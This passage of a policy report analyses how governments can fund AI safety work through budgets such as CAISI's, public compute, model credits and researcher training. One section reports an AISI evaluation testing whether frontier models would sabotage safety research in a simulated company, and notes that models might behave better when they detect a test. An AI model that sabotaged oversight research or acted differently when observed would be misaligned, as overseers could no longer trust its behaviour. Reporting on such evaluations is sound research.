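Some reports credit CAISI with $55 million instead. That figure comes from the explanatory statement for the 2026 appropriation, quoted by Federal Budget IQ. The statement directs "no less than $55,000,000" to NIST's AI research and measurement work as a whole, of which "up to $10,000,000" is for CAISI. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) describe the same split in a letter asking for more NIST funding. CyberScoop's *NIST, MITRE announce $20 million research effort on AI cybersecurity* describes some of NIST's other AI spending, on one centre for advanced manufacturing and another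 for the security of critical infrastructure.

For 2027, the White House has asked Congress to raise CAISI's budget to $27 million and fund 34 new AI posts. Gates and Szakal report a proposed increase from $11 million to $28 million. Their total probably includes $0.9 million in routine adjustments that the House committee counted separately.

The request would also cut $28 million from quantum technology and $19 million from biotechnology in the same NIST programme. Overall, the programme's budget would fall by $30 million. The House's spending bill gives NIST's laboratories $725 million, excluding projects chosen by individual members of Congress. Democrats on the House Appropriations Committee note that this is $119 million less than in 2026. If Congress raises CAISI's budget but keeps that total, the increase will have to come from other NIST laboratories' budgets.

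### The bill to make CAISI permanent

No statute establishes CAISI, so an administration can rename it, change its mission or close it. It opened as the US AI Safety Institute in 2023, and the Trump administration renamed it in June 2025. In January 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman, said he planned to establish it in law. He argued that it was unhealthy for every new administration to set up a new agency, according to MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI*.

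His bill, H.R. 9363, would authorise $20 million a year. The House Science Committee advanced it on June 25, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). FedScoop describes the vote as unanimous. Obernolte believes CAISI will need closer to $100 million a year and offered an amendment for that amount, but withdrew it because he couldn't yet tell exactly what the centre would need. The committee's senior Democrat said she would have supported the amendment.

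H.R. 9363 is part of a larger AI package that its sponsors split up so each committee could handle its own subject. None of the 11 bills had reached the House floor by September 17, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Obernolte hoped to combine them for a vote in December. If H.R. 9363 doesn't pass both chambers before the new Congress begins on January 3, a member will have to introduce it again.

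Passing the bill would make CAISI harder to abolish, but it wouldn't provide the $20 million. The White House's request for 2027 is already higher than that, and Congress can grant it without the bill. An advocate who wants CAISI to expand next year should therefore focus more on the appropriation. The bill matters more for whether CAISI still exists in five years.

### Canada and Singapore

Other governments started with smaller amounts. Canada's 2024 federal budget provided C$50 million over five years for a national AI safety institute. The government announced the money in April and launched the institute in November.

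In 2024 Singapore's government designated an existing organisation, the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University, as the country's AI safety institute. Two public agencies, the Infocomm Media Development Authority and the National Research Foundation, had put S$50 million into the centre in 2022. The designation gave Singapore an institute almost immediately, but the S$50 million was not new money for AI safety. The designation may also have relabelled some of the centre's existing work.

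### How the Alignment Project pooled its money

AISI's Alignment Project pays for alignment research outside the institute. The British government launched it in July 2025 with £15 million from several funders. At a summit in India in February 2026, the government announced that the total had reached £27 million and that the project was backing about 60 studies. OpenAI provided £5.6 million of the increase.

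Computer Weekly's *UK AI alignment project gets OpenAI and Microsoft boost* lists other supporters, including British and Australian public bodies, companies such as Microsoft, Anthropic and Amazon Web Services, and philanthropic funders such as Schmidt Sciences. The grants come with access to computing and advice from AISI's scientists. If the first 60 studies used the whole £27 million, they would average £450,000 each.

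Pooling probably helped in several ways. AISI's researchers could assess proposals for funders that lacked their own experts, which matters because the field is short of grantmakers. Companies could support research outside their own laboratories, and Mia Glaese, a vice-president of research at OpenAI, argued that the hardest problems need independent teams testing different assumptions. Researchers could apply to one programme instead of approaching a dozen funders.

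The arrangement also gives companies a stake in research that may find fault with their products. An expert board advises the project, but a researcher who hopes for another grant might still hesitate to criticise a company that helps fund it. A government can reduce this risk by letting companies contribute to the pool without choosing the projects.

### Working out what a programme adds

The £27 million is the size of the pool, which is probably larger than the amount it added to safety research. Some of the philanthropic funders already specialised in AI safety and would have spent their money on other safety projects. To estimate a programme's additionality, an evaluator can calculate

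A = G − D + P

G is the public money. D is the money from other sources that safety research lost because of the programme. P is the private money that came into safety research only because of the programme.

A £30 million programme might receive £18 million from the government and £12 million from private funders. If the private funders would have given £7 million of that to other safety research anyway, P is £5 million. If a company cancels £4 million of its own safety research because the programme covers the same question, D is £4 million. The programme then adds £18 million − £4 million + £5 million, or £19 million. If the extra demand also raises salaries and other research costs by 10 percent, the £19 million buys only as much as £17.3 million would have bought before.

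The loss from crowding out depends on what the displaced funder does next. If a government takes over a grant that Coefficient Giving would have made, and Coefficient gives the money to another safety group, the field loses nothing and D is zero. But if public funding lets an AI company move its safety researchers to capability research, the field loses their work. Crowding out is therefore probably a smaller problem with foundations committed to the field than with companies.

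### Evidence from other kinds of research

*Is Public R&D a Complement or Substitute for Private R&D?* (David, Hall and Toole, 2000) reviewed 35 years of statistical studies on whether public research money replaces private money. Eleven of the 33 results it compared showed that it did on balance. These included 9 of the 19 results for individual firms or smaller units, but only 2 of the 14 for whole industries or countries.

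The gap between the two groups has several possible explanations. Figures for a whole industry can include benefits to firms that didn't receive a grant, such as those that build on a government-funded discovery. But a promising new technology could also attract both public and private money without either causing the other. And if public spending drives up researchers' pay, private spending can rise without any company doing more research.

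In *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen (2019) addressed the problem of a common cause by studying defence research. Governments often change defence budgets because of wars or politics, not because an industry has promising ideas. The economists used these changes to predict how much public research money each industry would receive, then checked whether private research followed. They used data on industries across developed countries and on individual French firms.

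Their estimates imply that a 10 percent rise in public research funding leads to about 5 percent more private research spending in the same industry or firm. They also found that research employment rose, so higher pay can't explain the whole effect. However, Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, found that US federal research spending raised the pay of scientists and engineers substantially, and that studies ignoring the pay increase could overstate the benefits of that spending by as much as 30 to 50 percent.

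The defence estimate is hard to apply to AI safety. The private money drawn in by each public dollar is the percentage response, 0.5, multiplied by the existing ratio of private to public spending. Where companies spend four times as much on research as the government, each public dollar brings in two private dollars. Anthropic's safety compute alone may cost $1.2 billion a year, 120 times CAISI's budget, so the same calculation would suggest that each extra dollar for CAISI brings in $60 from Anthropic, which is not believable.

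Defence research also gives companies something to build on and sell, often to the same government. Safety research can do this too, for example when it makes a model reliable enough for a hospital to buy, and public money might then draw in private money. It is less likely to do so for research on catastrophic risks, which companies have little commercial reason to fund, but there is also less private money for it to replace. It seems sensible to plan on each public dollar for such work adding about one dollar, before accounting for any rise in pay, and to treat any private contributions as extra.

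### Cuts elsewhere in the budget

A government can expand its AI safety institute while cutting funding for the universities that train the institute's future staff. For 2027, the White House proposed raising CAISI's budget by about $16 million and cutting NSF's from $8.8 billion to $4.0 billion. NSF estimated that it would then fund 7 percent of competitive proposals instead of 18 percent, which would mean more than 60 percent fewer awards if the number of proposals stayed the same.

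The proposed NSF cut is about 300 times as large as CAISI's increase, so the two proposals together would leave AI safety research with less money if more than one dollar in 300 of the cut would have supported it. Most of the lost research would have nothing to do with AI safety, because NSF funds all kinds of science. But NSF paid for the platform that lets academics study the inside of large language models, so a net loss is quite plausible. Even with $100 million a year for CAISI, the field would lose money if safety research made up more than about 2 percent of the cut.

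Congress has so far refused to make cuts on this scale. The White House proposed cutting NSF by 57 percent for 2026, but Congress provided $8.75 billion, down from $9.06 billion the year before. FedScoop's *House, Senate lawmakers ignore requested Trump cuts at key science agencies* reports bipartisan support for the agreement. For 2027, the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* proposes $8.8 billion. That bill is not law, but the stopgap keeps funding largely at 2026 levels in the meantime.

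A proposed cut could still do harm if universities prepare for it by admitting fewer students, though there is little direct evidence of this so far. Liu quotes a University of North Carolina researcher who said his computer science department had limited recruitment to three graduate research scholars for lack of money, but that limit began in 2024, before the administration proposed either cut.

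### Moving money that agencies already have

An administration that doesn't want to wait three years can redirect part of an existing budget. The policy memo *Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies* (Kraprayoon, 2025) proposes that agencies move 5 to 10 percent of their AI research funds to security and reliability. NSF's request for 2027 includes $655 million for AI, so NSF alone would provide $33 million to $66 million a year, several times CAISI's present budget.

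The memo also identifies quicker ways to award the money. NSF already has two programmes for small, fast grants, EAGER and RAPID, and some agencies can use flexible contracts or offer prizes. Kraprayoon proposes recruiting researchers for fixed terms to run fast grants, as part of a fellowship programme that would cost about $40 million a year. NSF could start with a pilot of $5 million to $10 million under its existing powers. Recruiting researchers would address both the shortage of grantmakers and the delay, but the recruits would have less time for their own research.

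Under the 2026 spending agreement, federal agencies need Congress's approval to create or eliminate programmes with redirected funds, or to cut a programme's staff or funding by more than 5 percent, according to MeriTalk's *Congress Unveils $180B ‘Minibus’ Funding Deal*. An agency could probably make a 5 percent shift by favouring safety proposals within its existing AI programmes. Taking 10 percent from one programme to set up another would probably require permission from the appropriations committees.

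## Supplying compute from public sources

A government can build a cluster (a large group of linked chips) for safety researchers, reserve time on one it already owns, or rent chips from cloud companies. It can also negotiate credits that let researchers use companies' AI models for free. Britain has tried all of these, mostly through the AI Research Resource (AIRR), a group of public supercomputers that approved researchers use for free.

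### Building a cluster

AIRR started with £100 million in the spring budget of 2023. The government raised this to £300 million at its AI Safety Summit that November, according to *£300 million to launch first phase of new AI Research Resource* from UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the country's main public funder of science. The service launched in July 2025, 28 months after the first announcement, although some researchers had access in the months before.

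The largest machine, Isambard-AI in Bristol, has 5,448 Nvidia chips, and Dawn in Cambridge has 1,024 Intel chips. The UK government's *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK* puts spending on the two at about £350 million by 2030. If all 6,472 chips ran continuously for five years, they would cost about £1.20 per chip-hour, or about £1.80 if they were busy 70 percent of the time.

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) plans to expand AIRR twentyfold by 2030 for over £1 billion (*UK Compute Roadmap*, 2025). In June 2026 the Prime Minister announced another machine, costing £750 million. According to DSIT's *Expression of Interest* (2026), the first part should open in early 2028, about 20 months after the announcement, and the full service in the financial year ending March 2030. In late July 2026 DSIT was still looking for a site.

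DSIT will decide who can use the machine, and the host will keep it running. A safety group with time on a cluster like this can train its own models, deliberately give them flaws and record what happens inside them.

### Reserving time on an existing cluster

Reserving time on an existing machine is much faster, since the chips are already running. DSIT has promised AISI dedicated time on AIRR and lets the institute decide how to use it. Before the service began, a presentation by STFC (2024), the research council for large scientific facilities, listed the institute, under its former name, among the groups with a separate allocation on Isambard-AI.

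The University of Bristol's *AI Minister takes the stage with global tech giants* (2026) confirms that AISI uses the machine to study the risks of advanced AI, but doesn't say for how many hours. DSIT's roadmap doesn't give AISI's share either, so an outsider can't work out from these accounts how much of AIRR goes to safety research.

Researchers outside AISI have to apply for compute. The smallest awards provide up to 10,000 chip-hours over three months, enough to run fewer than five chips continuously. The UK government's *AI open access call* offered up to 8 million chip-hours on Isambard-AI in 2026, in awards of 50,000 to 1.4 million. The largest of these would run 160 chips for a year, which is enough for serious experiments on medium-sized models but far too little to train a frontier model.

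Applications closed on July 17, and projects could start from August 24. UKRI saved time by having applicants review each other's proposals, then using a partly random draw among those that scored well enough. UKRI and the responsible ministry made the final decisions.

The call's priority areas were AI for scientific discovery, engineering biology, fusion, materials, medicine and quantum technology. A safety group could apply under the first, which includes new algorithms, but reviewers scored proposals partly on how well they fitted a priority. The UK government's *Sovereign AI AIRR launch opportunity* (2025), a call for researchers developing frontier AI, didn't list safety either. Adding safety to the list would require no new hardware.

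Reserving hours for safety research leaves fewer for other users. Isambard-AI can supply at most about 48 million chip-hours a year. Sovereign AI's *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026) reports more than 200 applications in three months for over 67 million hours, about 1.4 times the machine's yearly capacity. Some applicants probably asked for more than they needed. Even so, the state's fund for British AI companies competes strongly for time on the machine and can award a company up to 1 million hours. Reserving another 5 percent of Isambard-AI for safety would use about as many hours as two of the largest awards.

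In an emergency, the government can move even faster, because the terms of the open access call let officials pause a user's access for urgent national needs. That could free thousands of chips within days, but it would interrupt experiments that other researchers had planned for months.

### Renting from cloud companies

Renting compute avoids construction, but a government can still take a long time to sign the contract. DSIT's *AIRR Expansion AI Cloud Compute* (2025) describes a plan to hire one firm that would buy cloud compute from several providers and connect it to AIRR. DSIT published its first notice in September 2025 and was still consulting possible suppliers in February 2026. In July it described the cloud service as still to come.

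In a smaller pilot, the UK government planned to provide cloud access within weeks, taking applications from July 17 to 24, 2026, and bringing successful applicants onto the service in August. The *Cloud access call* offered up to £400,000 of cloud time per project, but only to small and medium-sized companies. At an assumed price of £3 per chip-hour, that would rent about 15 chips for a year.

AISI's Alignment Project has a similar arrangement for safety researchers. When the project launched, the UK government announced up to £5 million in cloud computing credits from Amazon Web Services (AWS). At the same assumed price, these would pay for about 190 chips for a year. Researchers can use rented chips to run their own programs, and to run, alter or inspect openly available models.

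Renting chips at £3 an hour costs more than using a busy public cluster. But renting makes more sense for a project that needs many chips for a month, or for a government that expects newer chips to make its own cluster obsolete.

### The £200 million of model credits

In October 2026 the British government announced an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public money. Eastern Eye reports that OpenAI and Anthropic will provide the lab with up to £200 million in credits. According to TechRadar's *The UK government wants to invest £100 million*, the lab will spend the credits on the companies' AI models.

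A model credit is a prepaid right to send requests to a model and receive its answers. The model runs on chips that the company providing it owns or rents, so a lab using credits doesn't need a building, power supply or engineers for its own cluster. The lab can also use models that no public cluster could run because companies keep their parameters secret.

The lab can't use these credits to train its own model, look inside Claude, rent chips for an openly available model or hire anyone. The companies choose which versions to offer and can withdraw old ones, after which nobody can repeat experiments on them. They may also block the requests that interest a biosecurity researcher most, such as a test of whether a model would help someone make a pathogen more dangerous. Testing the model without its safeguards would require the company's permission.

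The £200 million is also hard to compare with a cash grant. It is a maximum and presumably reflects the price customers pay. If running the models costs half that price, the credits would cost the companies £100 million. If the lab would otherwise have spent £30 million on model use, the credits free £30 million of its budget for staff and equipment. The remaining credits give it more model use, which may be worth much less to it than their stated value.

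If the companies provide the full amount, they will supply two-thirds of the lab's announced resources. The government may then find it harder to criticise them, and the lab may study their models, which it can use for free, more than their competitors'. The companies could also learn from the requests what the researchers are testing.

A contract could reduce these problems by fixing the amount for several years, limiting what the companies may record and giving them no say over publication. The lab could also keep some cash for studying other developers' models. The government hasn't published the lab's remit, so it's unclear how much of the work will be AI safety research.

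The Alignment Project, which both companies also help fund, depends on them less. UK AISI offers its grantees cloud credits as well as model credits, so they can study openly available models from developers that don't fund the project.

| Route | Time until use, in British examples | Cost to the government | Who controls access | Research it allows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build a cluster | 20 to 28 months | About £350 million for two machines by 2030 | Ministry | Training, altering and inspecting models whose parameters researchers have |
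| Reserve time | About six weeks through an open call | Little new money, but other users lose hours | Ministry, research funder or AISI | The same, within the hours reserved |
| Rent from a cloud company | Weeks for a pilot, over ten months for the full service | £3 per chip-hour (assumed) | Research funder, within the provider's terms | The same, usually on fewer chips |
| Accept model credits | Possibly days once a contract is in place | Little or no cash | Public lab chooses users, company sets terms | Testing how a closed model behaves |

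### Public compute in the US and the EU

The US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) depends more on borrowed machines. The NSF started it as a pilot in January 2024 with computing, data and software from federal agencies and companies. According to the NSF, it has since supported more than 800 research projects and has over 25 private partners. One partner, the cloud company Voltage Park, donated a million hours on Nvidia H100 chips in 2025 (Brooks, 2025), enough to run about 114 chips continuously for a year.

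NAIRR's capacity can't be summarized by a single chip count, as Isambard-AI's can, because partners contribute different machines for different periods. The San Diego Supercomputer Center will now run NAIRR's operations under a five-year, $35 million award (Bruch, 2026, *Strengthening America’s AI Ecosystem*). The award pays for a shared portal, support and coordination rather than a large new cluster.

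US researchers and educators apply to the NAIRR Pilot with an estimate of the computing they need. The pilot's early *NAIRRPilot Call Instructions* asked for projects that would finish within six months. Staff would move a good proposal to another machine if the chosen one couldn't supply enough computing, according to the pilot's *Frequently Asked Questions*. Six months is enough for many experiments on existing models, but a group that wants to study a question for three years would have to keep reapplying or find another source of computing.

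The pilot's first call, for work on "safe, secure, and trustworthy AI", led to 35 awards, according to MeriTalk's *NSF, DoE Award 35 Projects First-Round Access to NAIRR Pilot*. These are about 4 percent of the 800 projects, but that figure is a poor estimate of safety research's share of the pilot's compute. The call's theme covers far more than AI safety research, later rounds may have included other safety projects, and one project can use a thousand times as much compute as another. NSF's announcement doesn't break down chip-hours by subject, but its examples of NAIRR's work include one outside safety, a model that identifies agricultural pests.

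California has passed a law to plan a public computing cluster but, as far as the available records show, has not built one. *SB53*, signed in September 2025, provides for a 14-member consortium to design a public cloud called CalCompute and report by January 1, 2027. These provisions take effect only once the legislature appropriates money. As of May 2026, the UC CalCompute Coalition, which campaigns for the project, reported that the legislature had not yet done so.

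In August the State of California's *Report Section 11546.8 of the Government Code* still showed no report. Manifund's *CalCompute framework report research funding* shows that another group was seeking private donations to write one. The law leaves the cost, governance and rules of use to the consortium's report, so nobody yet knows whether safety researchers would have priority.

The EU's AI Factories combine public supercomputers with support for companies and researchers. By October 2025 the EU had selected 19 of them, at very different stages of construction. Start-ups and smaller firms can apply for free computing time, and universities can apply through research calls. In 2024 Juijn, in *Advanced AI*, recommended that EuroHPC, the EU's supercomputing body, stop trying to train general models that compete with those of the largest companies and use the compute for safety research and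 specialised scientific models instead. This would reallocate compute, and the companies hoping to train general models would lose the most. The proposal doesn't give a figure for the share of compute going to safety research at the time.

### Isambard-AI beside Colossus 2

Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that Colossus 2, then the largest AI data centre in operation, had a capacity of about 946 MW. Five percent of that is about 47 MW. Isambard-AI, Britain's largest public AI machine, has a limit of 5 MW, according to the trade publication AI Tech Connect. Safety researchers with 5 percent of Colossus 2 would therefore have more than nine times the power they would have with all of Isambard-AI, and about 47 times the power they would have with a fifth of it.

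The gap in useful computing is probably larger, because newer chips do more calculations with the same electricity. The comparison also leaves out differences in cooling and in how close each site runs to its limit.

Britain's next machine will only narrow the gap. DSIT expects to spend £750 million on a system that will eventually use 20 to 30 MW, or £25 million to £38 million per MW. At that price, 47 MW would cost £1.2 billion to £1.8 billion, excluding some operating costs. Access to a small part of one company's data centre could therefore provide more compute than a decade of British investment in AIRR. A public cluster has other advantages. The government decides who uses it, and researchers can study any developer's published models.

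### Limits on new hardware

Money can't shorten every step, and much has to be ready before the chips arrive. In its search for a site, DSIT asked possible hosts about land, cooling, network connections and security, and how much of their planned power supply still lacked full consent. The first part of the machine needs up to 10 MW by early 2028, and a site that can't get a grid connection by then will miss the date however quickly the building goes up. DSIT's roadmap forecasts that Britain will need at least 6,000 MW of AI data centre capacity by 2030, three times its total data centre capacity in 2025. The public machine will therefore compete with private ones for grid connections and engineers.

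The supply of chips is also limited. Juijn estimated in 2024 that yearly production of AI chips would have to rise more than 25-fold between 2023 and 2030 for training compute to keep growing at its historical rate. Each chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, which supplies data fast enough that the chip doesn't sit idle. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make almost all of this memory, and Micron said in December 2025 that it had already agreed on the price and volume of its entire 2026 supply. A government that placed a large order for chips in 2026 would have had to wait or take chips that another buyer wanted.

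Elasticities show how much of a public purchase is new supply. Suppose a one percent rise in price brings s percent more chips to market and leads other buyers to order d percent fewer. If a government buys P chips, then

new supply = P × s / (s + d)

With illustrative first-year values of s = 0.2 and d = 0.8, a purchase of 1,000 chips adds 200 to the world's total and takes 800 from other buyers. Over several years manufacturers can build factories, and if s rises to 2 while d stays at 0.8, about 714 of the 1,000 chips add to the total.

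If a government buys 1,000 chips for safety research, 800 of them might otherwise have gone to other buyers. If those buyers would have used 3 percent of the 800 for safety, the field loses 24 chips, for a net gain of 976. The purchase can therefore be worthwhile even when it mostly moves chips out of commercial products and capability research.

DSIT has set aside £150 million of Britain's £750 million for an advance market commitment, a promise to buy a product before anyone can deliver it in quantity. The commitment is meant to increase supply by buying new kinds of chip for running AI models, and it may help a small manufacturer finance production. But if that manufacturer needs the same scarce memory and factories as other chipmakers, its chips will partly replace theirs.

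### Access to frontier models

More chips don't give a safety group access to models whose parameters a company keeps secret, such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos. The kind of access a group needs depends on its research question.

Researchers can often test whether a model will help plan a cyberattack just by sending it requests. Testing how easily someone could remove its safeguards requires permission to train it further. Interpretability researchers need the model's parameters and the intermediate results it computes. Tracing the origin of a dangerous behavior may also require the training data and copies of the model saved during training. Studying whether a company would notice its own AI agents misbehaving requires the company's monitoring tools and logs.

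For AISI's study of sabotage, permission to use an unreleased model mattered more than thousands of extra chips. According to AI Tech Connect, the institute tested whether GPT-5 and three versions of Claude, one of which Anthropic hadn't yet released, would undermine safety research inside a simulated AI company. It used 270 scenarios and rewrote eight real research codebases to look like internal Anthropic projects. The developers kept the models' parameters, so AISI presumably ran the models through the companies' services rather than on Isambard-AI.

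The simulation let AISI run an experiment that would be risky inside a real company. But a model might notice that the projects are simulated and behave better than it otherwise would. AISI also used another Claude model to simulate the tools' responses, so the experiment depended on Anthropic for both the tested model and the simulator. Researchers could check how realistic the simulation was by running a study inside the company, if the company allowed it.

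AISI has unusually good access to AI models. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that AISI was the only government organisation outside the US to receive Claude Mythos for safety testing, and that it released its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model. In the US, CAISI, then under its former name, signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024 for access to major new models before and after release. These arrangements are voluntary, so a company that dislikes the results can offer less access next time.

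Academics usually have less access to models. Grantees of the Alignment Project can use model credits to test a closed model's behaviour, and the Northeastern platform lets researchers inspect large models that developers have published. Neither lets a university group look inside the newest closed models. This may not matter much if openly available models share the flaw under study, but it matters more when the flaw appears only in more capable models or comes from training methods the developer doesn't disclose.

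A government could ask a company to place a copy of a closed model on a public cluster, but a thief who obtained the parameters could run the model without safeguards. DSIT's security requirements for the next AIRR machine include checks on access, monitoring and staff training. These might be enough for a company to lend an older model, but not its best one. Letting approved researchers use the newest models on the company's own systems may be safer. The government would then need to negotiate for time on the company's chips as well as access to the model.

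## Recruiting and training safety researchers

A government can reserve supercomputer time within weeks, but training someone to lead the experiments may take years. The length of training depends mostly on how much the recruit already knows.

### Routes into the field

| Route | Time before the recruit does useful research | Effect on the number of safety researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Hire from another safety group | Weeks | None |
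| Recruit from other machine-learning work | Months | One more, taken from other work |
| Run a fellowship | Three months, or 9 to 15 with an extension | One more, if the fellow wouldn't have joined anyway |
| Fund a doctorate | About five years | One more, if the student stays in the field |
| Admit a researcher from abroad | Depends on the visa | One more in the country, but not in the world unless the person changes field |

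A new public institute will probably start by hiring from other safety groups. If AISI recruits someone from Redwood Research, the total number of safety researchers stays the same. The move can still be worthwhile if AISI has access to models that Redwood lacks.

Engineers who have trained language models for a product already know how to run experiments, but they need to learn which safety questions matter and what other people have tried. If they come from capability research, their move to safety research also leaves fewer people working on capabilities.

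Doctorates take much longer. Romer (2001), in *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand in the Market for Scientists*, puts the cost to the student at tuition plus four to eight years of lost earnings. Someone who starts in autumn 2027 would finish between 2031 and 2035, although doctoral students usually produce some research before they finish.

Immigration can bring in people who are already trained. Remote work is a partial substitute when a visa is slow or unavailable, and some fellowships allow it for exceptional candidates.

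### What a fellowship costs and produces

MATS is a fellowship that pairs newcomers with experienced researchers, mainly in Berkeley and London. About 2,200 people applied for its summer 2026 programme, which had around 100 mentors. Roughly 600 applicants reached the final stage, and MATS made about 120 offers.

The MATS summer programme lasted 12 weeks. Each fellow received a $15,000 stipend and $12,000 for compute, plus housing, meals and travel, according to MATS. Ryan Kidd, answering for the organisation, put the cost of each additional fellow at $40,800. A class of 120 would cost about $4.9 million at that rate.

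MATS is moving to three programmes a year. If each had 120 places, it would train 360 people a year for about $14.7 million. Some of them would work on policy, biosecurity or starting organisations instead of AI safety research. The $14.7 million also probably excludes extensions. MATS (2025) reported in a call for applications that about three-quarters of fellows continue for another 6 to 12 months with further funding.

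MATS reports that 80 percent of those who finished its program before 2025 work in AI safety or security, and that about 10 percent have co-founded an organisation or team in the field. A few went into capability research. An earlier MATS survey listed three, two of whom described their work as pretraining (the first and largest stage of training a model) at Anthropic.

Christopher Clay found a similar pattern across nine fellowships in *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*. He examined the profiles of 647 current and former fellows and estimated that about 80 percent of alumni still worked in AI safety. Another 4.5 percent or so worked at leading AI companies outside their safety teams. He made these judgements quickly, without a formal definition of safety work, and his sample included only people who had mentioned the fellowship on LinkedIn.

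Clay also found that 11 percent of fellows went on to another fellowship. A government that added up the graduates of several programmes would therefore count some people twice.

If 80 percent of fellows stay in the field, MATS spends about $51,000 for each one who stays. But nobody knows how many of them would have become safety researchers without the program. If half would have, the cost per additional researcher is $102,000, about a third of the $300,000 assumed earlier for employing one for a year.

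In a 2025 survey of MATS alumni, 32 people said the programme had improved their research or technical skills, 30 said it had strengthened their résumés, 24 cited professional connections and 21 cited a mentor's reference. Better skills add to what the field can do, whereas a better résumé may only help one candidate win a job that another would have taken, though it can also help an employer choose well. MATS warns that successful alumni were more likely to respond.

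A funder could get better evidence than alumni figures provide by following applicants who narrowly missed a place. MATS already has ranked lists and waiting lists, so it could compare people just above and just below the cut-off after two years. If nearly as many of the rejected group were doing safety research, the fellowship would be adding few people to the field.

### What a larger pay budget buys

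A government could also raise pay. Suppose every safety researcher earns the same amount, w, and the number of researchers, N, is

N = k × w^e

Here e is the elasticity of supply, and k stands for everything else that affects supply, including how many people have the right training. The pay budget, B, is the number of researchers multiplied by their pay, so

B = N × w = k × w^(1+e)

Pay is therefore proportional to B^(1/(1+e)), and the number of researchers to B^(e/(1+e)). The table shows how doubling the budget affects both, and how large a budget would double the number of researchers.

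| Elasticity (e) | Extra researchers from doubling the budget | Rise in pay | Budget needed for twice as many researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 9% | 84% | 283 times today's |
| 0.5 | 26% | 59% | 8 times |
| 1 | 41% | 41% | 4 times |
| 2 | 59% | 26% | 2.8 times |

Most of the money in the top two rows goes to people who were already in the field. Romer argues that US innovation policy made this mistake for 20 years by subsidising companies' demand for scientists without checking whether universities would train more of them.

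Training increases k instead of w. At $300,000 each, the 620 technical researchers counted in 2025 would cost $186 million a year. With e at 0.5, doubling their number through pay alone would mean raising everyone's pay to $1.2 million, for a total of about $1.49 billion a year. If fellowships instead produced 620 newcomers willing to work for current pay, the total would be $372 million a year. Training them would add a one-time cost of about $32 million, at MATS's prices and with 80 percent of fellows staying.

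Students also need to know what a career pays before its pay can influence their choice. Romer had an assistant ask 60 leading graduate programmes in science and engineering for information, and none reported the range of its graduates' salaries. Seven of ten business schools did so in their first reply. A government could publish data on pay, vacancies and graduates' careers in AI safety at very little cost.

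### How strongly scientists respond to pay

Goolsbee's 1998 study used wage data from the Current Population Survey, a large US household survey, and found that federal research spending raised scientists' pay. The increases were largest in fields connected with defence, such as physics and aeronautical engineering. *Rerouting the Pork Barrel* recounts that mining, civil, industrial and chemical engineers, who had little to do with defence, didn't get the same increases. This contrast makes it more likely that federal spending caused the rise, rather than a general shortage of engineers.

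Goolsbee also found that employers without federal money had to pay more. A university safety group on a fixed grant could face the same problem if a new public institute doubled salaries.

*Defensive Hiring and Creative Destruction* (Fernández-Villaverde, Yu and Zanetti, 2025) estimates how the number of inventors in a research field responds to the value of its patents. The study linked US patents from 1970 to 2019 to changes in companies' share prices. When the average patent in a field became 1 percent more valuable, the number of inventors applying for patents there rose by 0.14 percent. The response was weaker after 1995, at 0.07 percent.

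The 0.14 estimate used in the top row of the table probably understates the response to pay, because most of a patent's value goes to the employer. If a 1 percent rise in patent value increased inventors' pay by only 0.2 percent, the elasticity with respect to pay would be 0.7.

Safety research is also much smaller than the wider field of machine learning, so a few hundred engineers moving into it would transform it with little effect elsewhere. A planner might reasonably use an elasticity of 0.1 to 0.5 for the first year and 1 to 2 over five years, then replace these guesses with results from the programme's own job offers.

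AI companies can respond by raising the salaries they offer. Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues describe "defensive hiring", in which established firms recruit researchers partly to make them more expensive for new competitors. An AI company's counter-offers can weaken a public institute even if the company doesn't intend them to.

### Paying scientists to change subject

Most experienced recruits would have to leave other research. *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) estimated what it takes to redirect scientists who apply to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). The agency usually lets scientists propose their own topics but sometimes sets aside money for a narrow subject, such as brain tumours in children.

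Myers compared each scientist's earlier publications with the subjects of these competitions. He then used the money on offer and which scientists applied to infer how much funding would make up for a given change of direction. His summary of the research, *Scientist led or mission oriented* (Myers 2019), puts the expected funding needed for a 30 percent change at roughly $4 million, more than any common NIH grant provides. According to an abstract of the 2018 working paper, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), a smaller change, of one standard deviation, requires four times the funding, or an extra $1 million a year.

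Similarity to researchers' past work affected applications far more than money did. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) reports that being in the top percentile of similarity had about 100 times as much effect on applications as being at the 80th percentile.

Myers also tracked scientists after the awards, comparing those with equally good proposals whose chances of winning differed because of unrelated limits on the NIH budget. Winners published more, and closer to the competition's subject, but both effects faded after four to five years. A one-off safety grant might therefore produce a few useful papers without giving the field a permanent researcher. But the 2020 paper also finds that targeted competitions may attract more productive scientists, enough to more than cover the extra cost.

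The $4 million doesn't transfer directly to AI. It is a research grant that pays for staff and equipment, not a bonus for the scientist. Changing subject should also be easier in machine learning than in biology, because the same programming skills and chips can serve both capability and safety research, whereas a biologist may have to replace animals, instruments and much of a laboratory.

AI researchers may give up a lot of pay to work on safety. If a company offers $600,000 a year and a safety group offers $300,000, someone who moves for four years gives up $1.2 million. A government could test how much lower pay and the time needed to learn the field each deter researchers by offering some a salary supplement and others six paid months of study.

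### Mentors and research judgement

A class of 1,000 fellows would need about 830 mentors at a ratio of 100 mentors for every 120 fellows. That is about a third more than the 620 technical researchers counted in 2025, some of whom are probably too inexperienced to supervise. MATS's mentors already work for Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, AISI, Redwood and METR, so a government that launches a rival fellowship may be asking the same people to mentor.

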